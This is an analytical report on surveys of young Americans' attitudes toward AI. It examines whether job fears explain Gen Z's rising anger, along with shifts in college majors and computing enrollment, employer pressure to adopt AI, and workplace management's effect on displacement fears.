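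Asking about worry also produces a different result from asking about likelihood. A worker who puts the chance of losing her job to AI at one in ten could truthfully tell Gallup that she is worried and that the loss is not very likely. This probably explains part of the difference between the 27% who worry and the 18% who think elimination is likely. The polls were also six months apart, while the fear was growing.

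The answer options also matter, and they are enough to explain why Pew's figure is lower than those from Bentley and Elon. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 14% did. Among those who chose one of the other three answers, about 83% expected fewer jobs, compared with 71% of the whole sample.

People should fear job losses more over 20 years than over five, since more can happen, but this is hard to see by comparing different polls because they vary in too many other ways. A larger share of people expected fewer jobs within ten years in the Bentley survey than within 20 years in Pew's. The effect is easier to see in 2017, when Gallup asked the same people about both five and 20 years. Only 5% of college graduates thought technology would probably eliminate their job within five years, compared with 16% of other workers, but the two groups didn't differ significantly when asked about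 20 years. Graduates seem to have thought of automation as a danger that would reach them later.

In the same 2017 survey, younger workers were about as likely as older ones to think their jobs were at risk. Young people should be more worried than older people when asked about a long period, because a 25-year-old will still need a job in 20 years and a 60-year-old probably won't. Their similar answers suggest that the age gap in Gallup's more recent polls is due to changes since 2017, not just to young people having longer careers ahead.

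The choice of respondents also affects the comparison between generations. Only people with jobs can answer a question about losing one, so Gallup's figures on jobs becoming obsolete or being eliminated leave out students and unemployed graduates, who may have the most reason to fear not being hired. If AI had already kept some young people out of work, the polls of workers would not count them.

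## Whether job fears explain the rise in anger

In its 2026 survey, Gallup also asked all 1,572 respondents whether AI makes them curious, anxious, angry, excited or hopeful. The table shows the share who agreed or strongly agreed.

| AI makes me … | All, 2025 | All, 2026 | Daily users, 2026 | Non-users, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | Not asked | 49% | 69% | 28% |
| Anxious | 41% | 42% | 28% | 60% |
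| Angry | 22% | 31% | 18% | 59% |
| Excited | 36% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% | 38% | 2% |

The nine-point rise in anger is too large to be due to chance. The margin of error for the difference between the two years is about 3.9 points at these percentages, so the true rise was probably between 5 and 13 points. Anxiety barely changed, although Walsh wrote in Education Week that it was growing.

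Only a minority of Gen Z, 31%, still feel angry about AI. People who never use AI account for a large part of that, about 11 percentage points, because they make up 19% of Gen Z and 59% of them are angry.

### The theory that job prospects are behind it

Gallup's Zach Hrynowski has linked the anger to work in several interviews. He explained his "working theory" to The 74 by imagining a high school senior or college student saying, "I spent all this money and now it's turning my industry upside down." In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), he suggested that AI may be causing the anger by worsening the prospects of entry-level workers, and pointed out that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest.

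The argument has four premises:

1. Anger about AI rose between 2025 and 2026.
2. Anger is highest among the people closest to the job market.
3. Those people fear for their jobs or careers.
4. That fear is what makes them angry.

The published data clearly support only the claim that anger rose. The claim about age comes from Hrynowski, who is probably reliable because he has the data, but Gallup has not published anger by age. The Up and Up reports a similar pattern for anxiety, which is less common among people aged 14 to 21 than among those 22 and over.

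Even if older Gen Zers are angrier, that doesn't explain why anger rose. In March 2025, before the rise, AI made 53% of adult Gen Zers anxious, compared with 21% of those at school, according to the Walton Family Foundation. A similar gap in anger may have existed then. If job fears explain the rise, anger should have grown most among people near the job market, but nobody has published figures on that.

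It is also unclear which Gen Zers are closest to the job market. The oldest were 29, and many had been working for years. The students Hrynowski described to The 74 were mostly under 23. If anger keeps rising with age up to 29, it is not highest among people looking for a first job.

Direct polls suggest that young people, especially students, fear for their careers. *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026) reports that about 70% of college students in a 2025 Harvard poll saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. It is less clear how strong this fear is. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 23 of 28 students rated their career stress from AI at 4 or more out of 7, but 4 is the middle of the scale, and only 11 students rated their stress higher than that.

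The claim that job fears cause the anger has the least support. Gallup has not published a table that breaks down anger by beliefs about jobs, so nobody outside Gallup can tell whether the angry respondents are the ones who fear for their careers.

Research on other populations is mixed. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that people in Spain and Australia who saw AI as a threat to employment had more negative attitudes toward it. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), a study of Latin America, cites research in which anxiety about being replaced was common but did not strongly predict whether people accepted AI. These findings could both be true, since people can resent a tool and still accept it, but neither is about anger specifically.

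### Two patterns that seem to count against the theory

If more young people fear for their careers, more of them should presumably feel anxious about AI. Yet anxiety stayed level while anger rose.

Job fears could still have contributed to the rise in anger even if anxiety did not rise, because people who were already anxious may have become angry as well. The two feelings already overlapped in 2025. According to Gallup, 30% of Gen Z had only negative feelings about AI that year and 17% had both positive and negative ones, so 47% were anxious, angry or both. Since 41% were anxious and 22% were angry, about 16% must have been both, which is nearly three-quarters of the angry group. A graduate who worried about AI in 2025 might have become angry after a year of job applications that nobody answered. A student who worried about the climate might have become angry after learning that a data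 center was coming to town.

The differences by frequency of use are harder to reconcile with the theory. In Gallup's surveys of American employees, people who used AI several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their job as people who used it only occasionally. If that fear were the main source of Gen Z's anger, frequent users should be among the angriest, but 18% of daily users were angry, compared with 59% of non-users.

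The two comparisons are not exact, because the employees were of all ages and described their use at work, while Gen Z respondents described their use in daily life. Daily users may also fear for their jobs but be less angry because they are grateful for the help. Still, most of the difference in anger between users and non-users probably comes from something other than job fears. One likely reason is that people who are angry about AI refuse to use it.

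### Whether heavy users have become angrier

Hrynowski told The 74 that the heaviest users had become much less excited and hopeful and were "more angry". But Gallup describes anger among daily users as statistically similar to the year before. *The AI Paradox* is also inconsistent on this point, since its closing section describes negative sentiment as rising "even among frequent users".

Both descriptions could be accurate. About 350 of the 2026 respondents and 660 of the 2025 respondents used AI daily, going by the published percentages. With a design effect of 2.1, the margin of error for a change in their anger is about seven points. Their measured anger could have risen by several points without the change being statistically significant, and Hrynowski may have meant such a rise.

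He argued more broadly that the discontent extends beyond people who avoid AI. Among daily users, excitement fell 18 points and hope fell 11, which supports this well. Their anger doesn't support it, because if 18% of them were angry in both years, the share among everyone else must have risen from about 23% to about 35% to produce the overall rise.

### Other possible causes

#### Harm to learning

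Gallup asked how likely it is that AI designed mainly to complete tasks faster will make learning more difficult in the future. Of all respondents, 80% said this was very likely (34%) or somewhat likely (46%). The 74 reports that 83% of adults gave one of these answers, compared with 74% of school students. Older Gen Zers therefore also worry more about learning, so their greater anger doesn't favor job fears over worries about learning as the explanation.

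The worry that AI will harm learning is far more common than anger about AI. At least 49% of Gen Z expect this harm but don't say that AI makes them angry. It is also unclear whether the worry grew, because *The AI Paradox* gives no earlier figure for it. The share expecting AI to hurt careful thinking did not grow. Concern about learning may explain why many young people dislike AI, but it explains less well why more of them became angry within a year.

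#### Distrust of technology companies

Hrynowski also suggested to The 74 that young people's distrust of AI may come from what they have learned about social media. Many of them came of age while the US surgeon general, Vivek Murthy, was calling for warnings about social media use. Stewart and Tanner make a similar argument. They cite a 2023 analysis in which the youngest Americans had lost confidence faster than any other group in big technology firms, several of which now sell AI.

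This distrust built up over about a decade, so it doesn't by itself explain a jump in a single year. The two jury verdicts against social media companies that The 74 mentions can have influenced very few respondents, if any, because the juries reached them in March 2026 and Gallup stopped collecting answers on 4 March.

Distrust may matter more as AI spreads into schools, offices and phones. Young patients tell the psychologist Julie Lee that AI is being pushed on them with a "just deal with it" attitude, according to CBS News' *Why are more young people angry about AI?* (2026). An MIT student who came closest to anger in the same report complained that companies put profit first and push AI on consumers with little oversight. Only 5% of Americans in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll felt that the people and organizations leading AI development represent their interests, according to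 Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026).

#### The environment

Data centers use a lot of electricity, and often water, and disputes over them have spread across the United States. Stewart and Tanner report that 49% of Gen Z are extremely or very concerned about the environmental effects of data centers, compared with 37% of all adults. The timing of these disputes fits a recent rise in anger better than a decade of distrust does. But Gallup published no question about the environment, so, as with the explanation about jobs, there is no evidence that the people who are concerned are also the angry ones.

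#### Lower use among older Gen Zers

Gallup found that 48% of Gen Z adults use AI at least weekly, compared with 56% of school students. People who use AI less tend to be angrier, so adults' lower use could help to explain why the oldest in Gen Z are the angriest.

The eight-point difference in AI use between adults and students probably explains little of the difference in their anger. Non-users are 41 points more likely to be angry than daily users, so even if the whole eight points came from adults who never use AI replacing students who use it daily, anger among adults would be only about 3.3 points higher. Changes in use can't explain the rise in anger either, since the share of Gen Z who never use AI fell from 21% in 2025 to 19% in 2026.

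#### A bad job market

Young people may also be angry about a poor job market and blame AI for it. Fortune (2026) reports that younger Americans view the job market about as negatively as in 2010, when the country was still suffering from the Great Recession. If they blame AI for this, job fears would be part of the cause of the rise in anger, even if AI had eliminated few jobs.

### What young people say in their own words

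The newsletter The Up and Up asked its readers and contributors what older generations fail to understand about their experience with AI. Its author, whose work the Walton Family Foundation supports, published 15 of the answers, five of them about work or careers. A 19-year-old in New York wrote that older people don't understand "how it is impacting my ability to get hired". A 20-year-old in North Carolina named threats "both in the job market and environmentally".

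The two people who expressed anger most plainly did not mention jobs. A 19-year-old in Pennsylvania wrote "I hate it" and objected that AI was "taking our data, water, and resources". An 18-year-old in Ohio described being "mad at myself because I find myself using it too much", and thought AI was making people dumb and reliant. Gallup's survey would count someone like the 18-year-old as a user, and that person might well agree that AI makes them angry, but for reasons unrelated to jobs.

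These answers are useful as a list of possible reasons for the anger, but they can't show how common each reason is. They come from people who already follow a newsletter about their generation, some as its "ambassadors", and the author chose which answers to print.

### The booing at graduation ceremonies

Two months after the survey, students at several American universities booed graduation speakers who praised AI. On 8 May 2026, the real estate executive Gloria Caulfield told graduates of the University of Central Florida that AI was "the next industrial revolution". They booed, and cheered when she recalled that AI had played no part in their lives a few years earlier. The next day, graduates of Middle Tennessee State University booed the record executive Scott Borchetta for saying that AI was rewriting music production. He replied, "Deal with it." In mid-May, Eric Schmidt, the former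 head of Google, faced repeated boos from an audience of about 10,000 at the University of Arizona.

Hrynowski told CBS News that the boos didn't surprise him, because he had already seen the mood in Gallup's data. Some graduates also gave the reason he had proposed. Sami Wargo, who had applied for about 30 jobs without getting one, joined in booing a speaker from the software company Adobe at Marquette University. She told Hollingsworth and Gecker that AI increasingly threatened her graduating class's jobs. For many of the openings she saw, employers asked applicants to "collaborate with AI", but she wasn't allowed to use it in most of her classes.

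Wargo's case is good evidence that job fears make some young people angry. Her complaint was about education as well as work, as was that of Olivia Malone, an Arizona graduate on her way to law school. Malone objected that her university penalized students for using AI and then invited a speaker who championed it. Other graduates gave several reasons. Maggie Simmons, who hopes to become a pediatrician, told NPR in a report carried by Michigan Public that she would have booed too. She mentioned harm to the planet and to minority communities as well as jobs.

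The boos are poor evidence of how many people feel this way. A few hundred people booing can be heard throughout a stadium, and nobody counted those who stayed quiet. Later audiences could also have got the idea from video of the first incident. Schlott (2026), in *Scaring college kids about AI coming for their jobs*, counted at least 25 graduating classes that heard speeches about AI. Some of those speakers were cheered for criticizing it, but news reports concentrated on the confrontations.

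The audiences weren't a cross-section of Gen Z either. According to 404 Media's *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the ‘Next Industrial Revolution’*, Caulfield was addressing graduates in the arts, humanities and communication. They hope to earn a living from writing, images or sound, all of which generative AI produces. Engineers or nurses might have reacted differently. But the hostility was not limited to graduates with poor prospects. At Harvard, where technology firms recruit heavily, students loudly applauded the comedian Ronny Chieng for telling them to "destroy AI", according to *Ronny Chieng says what everyone’s thinking about AI at Harvard* (General, 2026).

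Some protests had other causes. At Glendale Community College in Arizona, the audience booed after an AI system read out the wrong names for graduates crossing the stage. Part of the anger at Schmidt was about his name appearing in files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, though being named there does not imply wrongdoing. Stanford graduates who walked out on the head of Google in June chanted "free, free Palestine", according to The College Fix's *Pro-Palestinian Stanford grads storm out of stadium amid Google CEO commencement speech* (2026).

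### Data that would test the theory

Gallup could test part of the theory with data it already has. It could break down the anger figures for both years by age and by whether people were studying, working or looking for work. If Hrynowski is right, anger should have risen more among final-year students and first-time job seekers than among 14-year-olds or 28-year-olds with steady jobs. A similar rise in every group would suggest a cause that affects the whole generation.

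Gallup could also compare anger among workers who see more risk than benefit in AI with anger among other workers, though this wouldn't show which risks they meant. A better test would add two questions, one on whether people fear losing their job and one on whether they fear not being hired. If 916 respondents out of school were split evenly between those who fear for their careers and those who don't, Gallup could detect a difference in anger of about nine points. It would need to compare people who use AI equally often. It would also need to ask about learning, the environment and trust in companies in the same survey to see which concern best predicts anger.

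Even a strong link between job fears and anger would not prove that the fear comes first, because someone who already hates AI will readily agree that it destroys jobs, ruins education and wastes water. Since Gallup uses a standing panel, it could survey the same people again in its next survey, due in 2027, and check whether those who had become more afraid for their careers later became angrier. Researchers could test this more directly by showing each of several randomly chosen groups a news story about entry-level hiring, cheating in schools or a new data center, and then asking how angry AI makes them.

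## How young people are changing their studies and career plans

If young people fear for their careers, we would expect some to change what they study and which jobs they aim for. Surveys cover three responses to AI: expecting to need it, wanting to learn it, and moving away from work it threatens. A person can have one of these responses without the others. A graphic design student might expect every future employer to demand AI skills, not want to learn them, and switch to nursing. A classmate with the same expectation might take an AI course without feeling any fear.

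### Expecting to need AI

In Gallup's 2026 survey, 52% of school students agreed that college or other further study would require them to know how to use AI, up from 47% in 2025. For future jobs, the figure was 48%, little changed from 45%. Gallup describes students as more convinced that they will need AI for further study, but chance could explain either increase. The margin of error for the 656 school students in 2026 was 5.4 points. If about 1,460 of the 2025 respondents were at school, and weighting reduced precision as much for them as for the full sample, the margin for a change between the two years is about 6.5 points.

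Students' confidence that they will be able to use AI rose much more. In 2026, 56% agreed that they will be able to use AI in everyday life by the time they finish high school, up 12 points. A small part of this increase may be because the 2025 survey included 13-year-olds and the 2026 survey did not, and younger students use AI less. In Gallup's *Preparing the Heartland for an AI Future* (2025), which covers 20 states in the Midwest and South, 36% of middle school students used AI at least weekly, compared with 55% of high school students.

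Gallup suggests that schools may be part of the reason. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of students whose school has rules on AI rose from 51% to 74%, and the share of those students who were allowed to use it for schoolwork rose from 55% to 65%. The share of all students whose school expressly allowed AI therefore rose from about 28% to about 48%. In the 2025 survey, 57% of students whose schools allowed AI felt prepared to use it after graduation, compared with 32% of those whose schools did not. If permission caused that entire 25-point difference, extending it to another 20 percentage points of students would raise overall confidence by about five points, less than half of the increase.

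None of these answers measures fear. Students who expect to need AI at work may look forward to it, and a student who expects AI to do a whole job by itself might say she won't need to know how to use it. The statement about confidence also refers to daily life, where using AI takes less skill than using it well enough to be paid for it.

College students may have better grounds for their expectations, because some are already applying for jobs. In Christina Eid's annual survey of business students at American University, the share who said potential employers had asked about their ability to use AI rose from 12% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors*.

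### Wanting to learn it

Young office workers are much less interested in learning AI than their older colleagues. In June 2026, the talent services firm Seramount surveyed more than 1,800 white-collar employees of American companies with at least 500 workers, and it published the results in November. *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills* (Lin, 2026) reports the results by generation.

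| | Gen Z | Millennials | Gen X | Baby boomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want to develop or improve their AI skills | 18% | 36% | 46% | 43% |
| Use AI in their current role | 58% | 63% | 67% | 60% |
| Worry that using AI could lead others to question their skills | 22% | 10% | 10% | 8% |

The gap between Gen Z and millennials in wanting AI skills is probably real. If only 200 respondents were Gen Z and 600 were millennials, and weighting doubled the variance, the margin of error for the 18-point gap would be about 9 points. The 18% is harder to interpret, because Lin describes these workers as wanting to "develop or improve" their AI skills but does not give the question or the possible answers. If Seramount asked people to pick the skills they most wanted from a list, the remaining 82% may have wanted other skills more.

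Jessica Reif, a management researcher at the Wharton business school, told Lin that using AI is riskier for young workers because they have had less time to establish themselves as experts. Reif and two colleagues ran four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. People judged employees who got help from AI to be lazier, less competent and less diligent than those who got other help or whose use of help was not specified. In one experiment, managers who seldom used AI preferred job candidates who didn't use it, while managers who used it often preferred candidates who used it daily.

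The experiments found the same penalty regardless of the employee's age. Reif argues that it harms young workers more because they have no record of results to offset it. That is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

Stigma also seems too uncommon to explain most of the gap, at least if worry about others' opinions is the right measure of it. Suppose that this worry stopped everyone who had it from wanting AI skills. Then 40% of millennials without the worry would want them. If Gen Z workers without the worry were equally keen, 31% of all Gen Z workers would want AI skills, still far above the actual 18%. Stigma could explain more of the gap if measured more broadly, because only 27% of Gen Z workers felt comfortable acknowledging that they had used AI for a task, compared with about half of older workers. *Why half of Gen Z feels guilty using AI at work* (Stan, 2026) describes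 a global survey in which half of Gen Z felt guilty about using AI. Some of this discomfort may come from their own opinion of AI, since most young adults in the Wharton survey of October 2025 believed that it makes people lazier.

Weak belief in AI's benefits is at least as good an explanation for the gap in wanting AI skills. Seramount found that 30% of Gen Z workers thought AI helped them work more efficiently, compared with roughly half of older workers. That difference of about 20 points is similar to the gap in wanting AI skills. It also fits Gallup's surveys, in which the share of Gen Z who think AI speeds up work has fallen.

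Some young workers may also feel that they have already learned enough. In a survey by the software company UKG, 70% of Gen Z employees said they had taught themselves to use AI, compared with 58% of Gen X and 40% of baby boomers, according to ITPro's *Gen Z workers are keen on AI in the workplace*. But in Seramount's survey, Gen Z respondents were no more likely than older ones to use AI at work, which makes it doubtful that they were well ahead of them.

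School students seem more willing to learn to use AI. In the 20 states that Gallup surveyed in 2025, 51% were very or somewhat interested in a class on using AI, though only 14% had been taught to use it in any class. Expressing some interest in a class is easier than naming AI as a skill one wants to build, so the gap between the 51% and the 18% doesn't show that enthusiasm falls sharply when people start work.

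### Moving away from threatened work

The best-known figures on students changing course because of AI come from an October 2025 survey by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, which works to expand education after high school. The survey covered 3,801 students working toward associate or bachelor's degrees. Axios reports that 47% had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their field of study because of AI's possible effect on jobs or industries, including 14% who had thought about it a great deal. Sixteen percent had already changed fields for this reason.

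| | Thought about changing field | Changed field |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 47% | 16% |
| Men | 60% | 21% |
| Women | 38% | 12% |
| Associate degree students | 56% | 19% |
| Bachelor's degree students | 42% | 13% |
| Technology students | 70% | 25% |
| Vocational students | 71% | 26% |

Smaller shares of students in business (54%), the humanities (54%) and engineering (52%) had thought about it. Men's rates may be higher partly because men are heavily overrepresented in computing.

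The students who changed field because of AI's potential impact would include someone who left marketing for data science in the hope of building AI systems, as well as those trying to avoid AI. The results by field are especially easy to misread because they may refer to what students were studying at the time of the survey. If so, the 25% of technology students who had changed field include people who moved into technology or between technology subjects, while those who left technology for nursing count under health. This could explain the high figure for vocational students, some of whom may have chosen a trade because they thought AI could not do it.

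AI is also a reason some people enroll in college. According to Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, about one student in seven said preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason for enrolling, and 12% cited concern about AI's impact on the job market. The sample included students up to age 59, so the results are not specific to Gen Z.

Gallup recruited these students from an opt-in online panel, so the results have no meaningful margin of error, unlike those of its Gen Z surveys. People who join such panels may also spend more time online than other students and hear more about AI.

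Panels that pay people to complete surveys also risk careless answers, which distort small percentages most. If a tenth of respondents clicked yes or no at random, a true figure of 12% for students who had changed field would appear as about 16%. The 47% would hardly change, because random answers would average about 50%. The 22-point difference between men and women is probably more reliable than the figure for either sex, because a panel would have to misrepresent the two sexes in very different ways to create a false gap that large.

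### The fall in computing enrollment

Enrollment records avoid these problems because colleges supply them. The National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit, collects these records from American colleges. Its Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), published in October, gives early figures for the changes from autumn 2025 to autumn 2026.

| | Computer and information science | Health |
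|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates at four-year colleges | −12.4% | +6.2% |
| Undergraduates at two-year colleges | −12.3% | +4.3% |
| Graduate students | −10.4% | +2.0% |

Overall undergraduate enrollment rose by 0.6%, so students are leaving or avoiding computing in particular. The figures could still change. Palmer and Knott (2026) point out in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* that only about 46% of institutions had submitted data, and the final numbers are due in January. But the early estimate of a 7.7% fall at four-year colleges in autumn 2025 was close to the final 8.1%. Together, the 2025 and 2026 declines leave those colleges with about a fifth fewer computing undergraduates than in autumn 2024.

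A 12% fall in total enrollment implies a much bigger change in students' choices, because most of the students counted enrolled in earlier years. In a four-year program with equal classes and no dropouts, the total falls by 12% only if the new class is about half the size of the one that graduated. Some of the actual decline must come from students who drop out or switch. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that 85.0% of computer science students who started a bachelor's degree in autumn 2024 returned to college for a second autumn, the lowest rate among the ten largest fields. But that rate was only 1.3 percentage points lower than for the class that started in 2022, and it doesn't show how many students changed subject.

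The timing and direction of the 12% fall fit the Lumina-Gallup results. A year earlier, 70% of technology students had thought about changing field because of AI. Matthew Holsapple, who directs research at the Clearinghouse, also attributes part of the earlier decline to AI, according to Michigan Public (2026). But colleges don't record why students choose a subject, and the fall has several other possible causes.

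Holsapple also pointed to the drop in international students. This helps explain the graduate figures but does not explain the undergraduate figures well. National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring 2026 Enrollment Trends* shows that international graduate enrollment fell by 4.3% in a year, while international undergraduate enrollment rose by 3.9%. New federal loan limits, which took effect in 2026, likewise apply to graduate students.

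A weak market for programmers is a stronger rival explanation. *As Headwinds Abound, College Enrollment Ticked Up This Fall* mentions technology layoffs alongside AI and notes that computer science has always had ebbs and flows. Computer science enrollment fell after the dot-com crash of the early 2000s, before AI could write useful software. The recent decline followed years of rapid growth, and some of it would probably have happened without AI. Students who avoid computing because companies are hiring fewer programmers may fear for their careers without blaming AI.

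Some students have moved to related subjects. Engineering gained undergraduates in autumn 2025, and nearly 80,000 students were enrolled in data science and data analytics, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). In that report, Holsapple concludes that students "aren't stepping away from technology-focused fields". But data science can't have absorbed most of computing's losses. That autumn's percentages imply that computing lost about 53,000 undergraduates at four-year colleges and 31,000 graduate students in one year, slightly more than the entire enrollment data science had built up since 2020.

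### Whether AI skills reduce the fear

If fear came mainly from feeling unprepared, teaching young people to use AI should reduce it. The most recent large survey in Gallup's Gen Z series, the Walton Family Foundation's *Voices of Gen Z Study* (2026), can't show whether this is true because it has no results on AI skills or on fear of losing work to AI. Gallup surveyed 1,758 school students for the study in May and June 2026, and 60% felt prepared for the future in general. Gallup's *Engaged Students More Confident in Their Post-High School Future* reports a share of 43% in 2023, so students became more confident while AI was spreading.

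That confidence is most strongly related to school. Among the students most engaged at school, 81% felt prepared, compared with 27% of the least engaged. Confidence is lower among people who have left school. In the foundation's online summary, *2026 Voices of Gen Z Study* (2026), 51% of Gen Z adults feel prepared for the future, and only 35% of those with no education beyond high school do. Fear about careers could explain adults' lower confidence, but so could money, housing or health.

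AI skills may not reassure people much. They protect a worker from losing out to a colleague who uses AI better, but they offer less protection if the employer needs fewer people. In Gallup's polls of employees of all ages, frequent users of AI were more likely than occasional users to fear losing their jobs. Among the Gen Z workers surveyed in the 20 states, those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics felt most prepared for AI, with 61% at least somewhat prepared to use it in their jobs. Yet in the Lumina-Gallup study, technology students were among the most likely to consider changing fields because of AI.

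These comparisons are between groups, so they don't show whether the more skilled people within each group are less afraid. A programming student who uses AI well may worry less than a classmate who doesn't, even if both worry more than a nursing student.

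## How employers' pressure to use AI relates to the fear

People who dislike AI can avoid it at home, but at work their employer may decide for them. Some employers simply permit AI. Others encourage it, for example by paying for a chatbot subscription or having managers recommend it, but don't penalize staff who stay away. An AI mandate requires staff to use AI tools, though some employers with one don't check who complies. Other employers go further and judge staff by their AI use, so a worker who avoids it could miss a promotion.

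A policy that only allows AI use gives workers little new reason to worry about their jobs. If their reviews depend on using AI, they may fear losing out to more enthusiastic colleagues. If they must hand tasks to AI, they may also wonder how many people the company will need once it does those tasks well.

### What companies have demanded

In February 2026 the consulting firm Accenture told staff that it would consider their use of its AI tools in promotion discussions later that year. TechRepublic's *Accenture Ties Promotions to AI Adoption* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the firm had begun tracking some senior employees' weekly log-ins. Fortune (2026) adds that the policy exempts staff in 12 European countries, those working on US federal contracts and some joint ventures. The policy applies to promotions to leadership roles, so most of the people it affects are probably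 older than Gen Z.

The accounting and consulting firm KPMG decided to assess its staff, including the youngest, in their 2026 performance reviews on how well they had met the firm's AI objectives. It was already tracking how employees used tools such as Microsoft's Copilot. Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Staff to Be Rated on AI Usage in Yearly Performance Reviews* quotes Niale Cleobury, who leads KPMG's work on AI and its workforce, as saying that the responsibility to use AI extends "all the way down to our juniors".

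Meta made AI adoption a formal part of performance reviews and monitored each team's use on dashboards, but it also provided training and a game in which employees earn badges, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews*. When a company introduces pressure and training together, it is hard to tell which one changed how employees feel.

Companies that push AI sometimes deny that they mean to replace anyone. In 2025, customers accused the language-learning company Duolingo of choosing AI over its workers. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, responded that he did not see AI as replacing what employees do and that the company was hiring as fast as before (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

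### How common each kind of pressure is

The evidence on whether employers encourage AI use is much better than the evidence on whether they require it. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page that tracks AI at work among employees of all ages, covers how often people use it, whether their organization has adopted it and whether managers support it. It doesn't measure how many people must use AI or have their performance judged by it. An older survey, described in Pew Research Center's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (2025), asked whether employers encourage chatbot use. The main figure on requirements comes from a company called AI Resume Builder and is reported in IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026).

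| Situation | Share | Who is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization has integrated AI | 49% | Employees, August 2026 | Gallup |
| Organization has communicated a clear plan for AI | 26% | Employees, August 2026 | Gallup |
| Manager supports the team's use of AI ("strongly agree") | 36% | Employees where AI is integrated, May 2026 | Gallup |
| Employer encourages chatbots | 12% | Employees, October 2024 | Pew Research Center |
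| Employer discourages chatbots | 8% | Employees, October 2024 | Pew Research Center |
| Company requires some staff to use AI | 58% | Companies, September 2025 | IT Brew |

The 58% is the share of polled companies that require "a certain number of employees" to use AI. A firm with 1,000 staff that required it of ten programmers would count, so the figure doesn't show that most workers face a mandate. It also comes from a vendor's poll of 1,295 companies, which is weak evidence about American employers in general.

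Strong encouragement from managers seems uncommon. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that 47% of employees worked for an organization with integrated AI in the second quarter of 2026. If 36% of them had clearly supportive managers, that is about 17% of all employees. Another fifth of employees did not know whether their organization had integrated AI, which suggests that nobody was pushing them hard to use it.

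Employers encourage AI use most in the industries where workers use it most, so a trainee accountant is much more likely to feel this pressure than a trainee chef. In Pew's survey, 36% of workers in information and technology said their employer encouraged chatbot use, as did 24% in finance, insurance and real estate and 19% in professional services. By August 2026, Gallup found the highest rates of daily AI use in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%). Among all employees, 16% used AI daily and 32% used it at least a few times a week.

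Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that some employers require workers to use a specific number of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms. These examples don't show how common such strict mandates are.

### Rules and use among young workers

In Gallup's March 2025 survey of Gen Z, 55% of workers said their employer had no rules about AI, so most were under no formal pressure to use it. Only 30% used AI for work at least monthly, while 59% of Gen Z adults used it that often in general. Among the workers, 39% said they were allowed to use AI for work, 10% said they were not, 21% did not know, and the rest said AI didn't exist for their work.

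Young workers used AI more where the rules were clearer. Among those whose employer had an "extremely clear" policy that did not prohibit AI, 55% used it at least weekly, compared with 13% of those whose employer had no policy. Gallup's summary gives the share with such clear policies as 11% of all workers, but its text gives it as 11% of those whose employers had rules, which would be only about 5% of all workers. If the survey included roughly 1,360 workers, the margin of error for the 55% would be about 12 points using the first figure and 17 using the second. Either way, the 42-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

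The gap does not prove that clear rules cause people to use AI. A law firm has more reason than a restaurant to write an AI policy, and its staff have more use for AI. Gallup found the same pattern among employees who said AI was available for their work, so availability alone doesn't explain the gap. But AI could still be more useful to some of those employees than to others.

Gallup published no comparable figures for 2026, although Hrynowski's comment that workplaces had become more likely to set AI policies suggests that it asked again. *The AI Paradox* warns that employers who speed up AI adoption may worsen a "trust deficit" among young workers. Without the workplace results, it is impossible to check whether young workers under more pressure to use AI trust it less.

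### Gallup's study of fear among frequent users

The best evidence on how AI use relates to job fears comes from Gallup's surveys of employees of all ages. *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026) analyzes four waves, from 2023 to early 2026, in which Gallup asked employees about losing their jobs to technology within five years. Makridis could compare workers with one another and, because Gallup surveys some of the same people repeatedly, could also track how those people's answers changed over time.

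A comparison over time removes the influence of anything about a worker that stays the same, such as a pessimistic personality. Makridis also controlled for trends in each industry and occupation. Otherwise, if AI use and worry both rose among programmers generally, for example, use could appear to cause the worry.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Frequent users compared with less frequent users, share calling job loss "very likely" | More than double in most waves; the widest gap, in 2024, was 6.7 points |
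| Frequent AI use and perceived risk of displacement, main estimates | 3 to 12.9 points higher |
| Workers who strongly agree that they feel respected, or that the organization cares about their wellbeing | About 6 to 7 points less likely to fear displacement |
| Effect of the highest respect rating on the link between frequent use and fear | 6.8 points smaller |
| Effect of the highest wellbeing rating on the same link | 9.0 points smaller in the working paper, 11.1 in Gallup's article |
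| Workplace quality one standard deviation higher | 13% to 24% lower odds of reporting a greater risk |

Frequent use here means daily or a few times a week. One standard deviation in workplace quality is roughly the difference between an average workplace and one better than five in six others. If 18% of workers in average workplaces thought their job would probably disappear, odds 13% to 24% lower would reduce that share to between 14% and 16%.

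Good management matters most for frequent AI users. In the respect model with the most controls, frequent use raises perceived risk by 6 points. If the 6.8-point reduction comes from the same model, frequent users who feel fully respected are no more afraid than other workers. Makridis found that management made little difference to the fear among people who seldom use AI.

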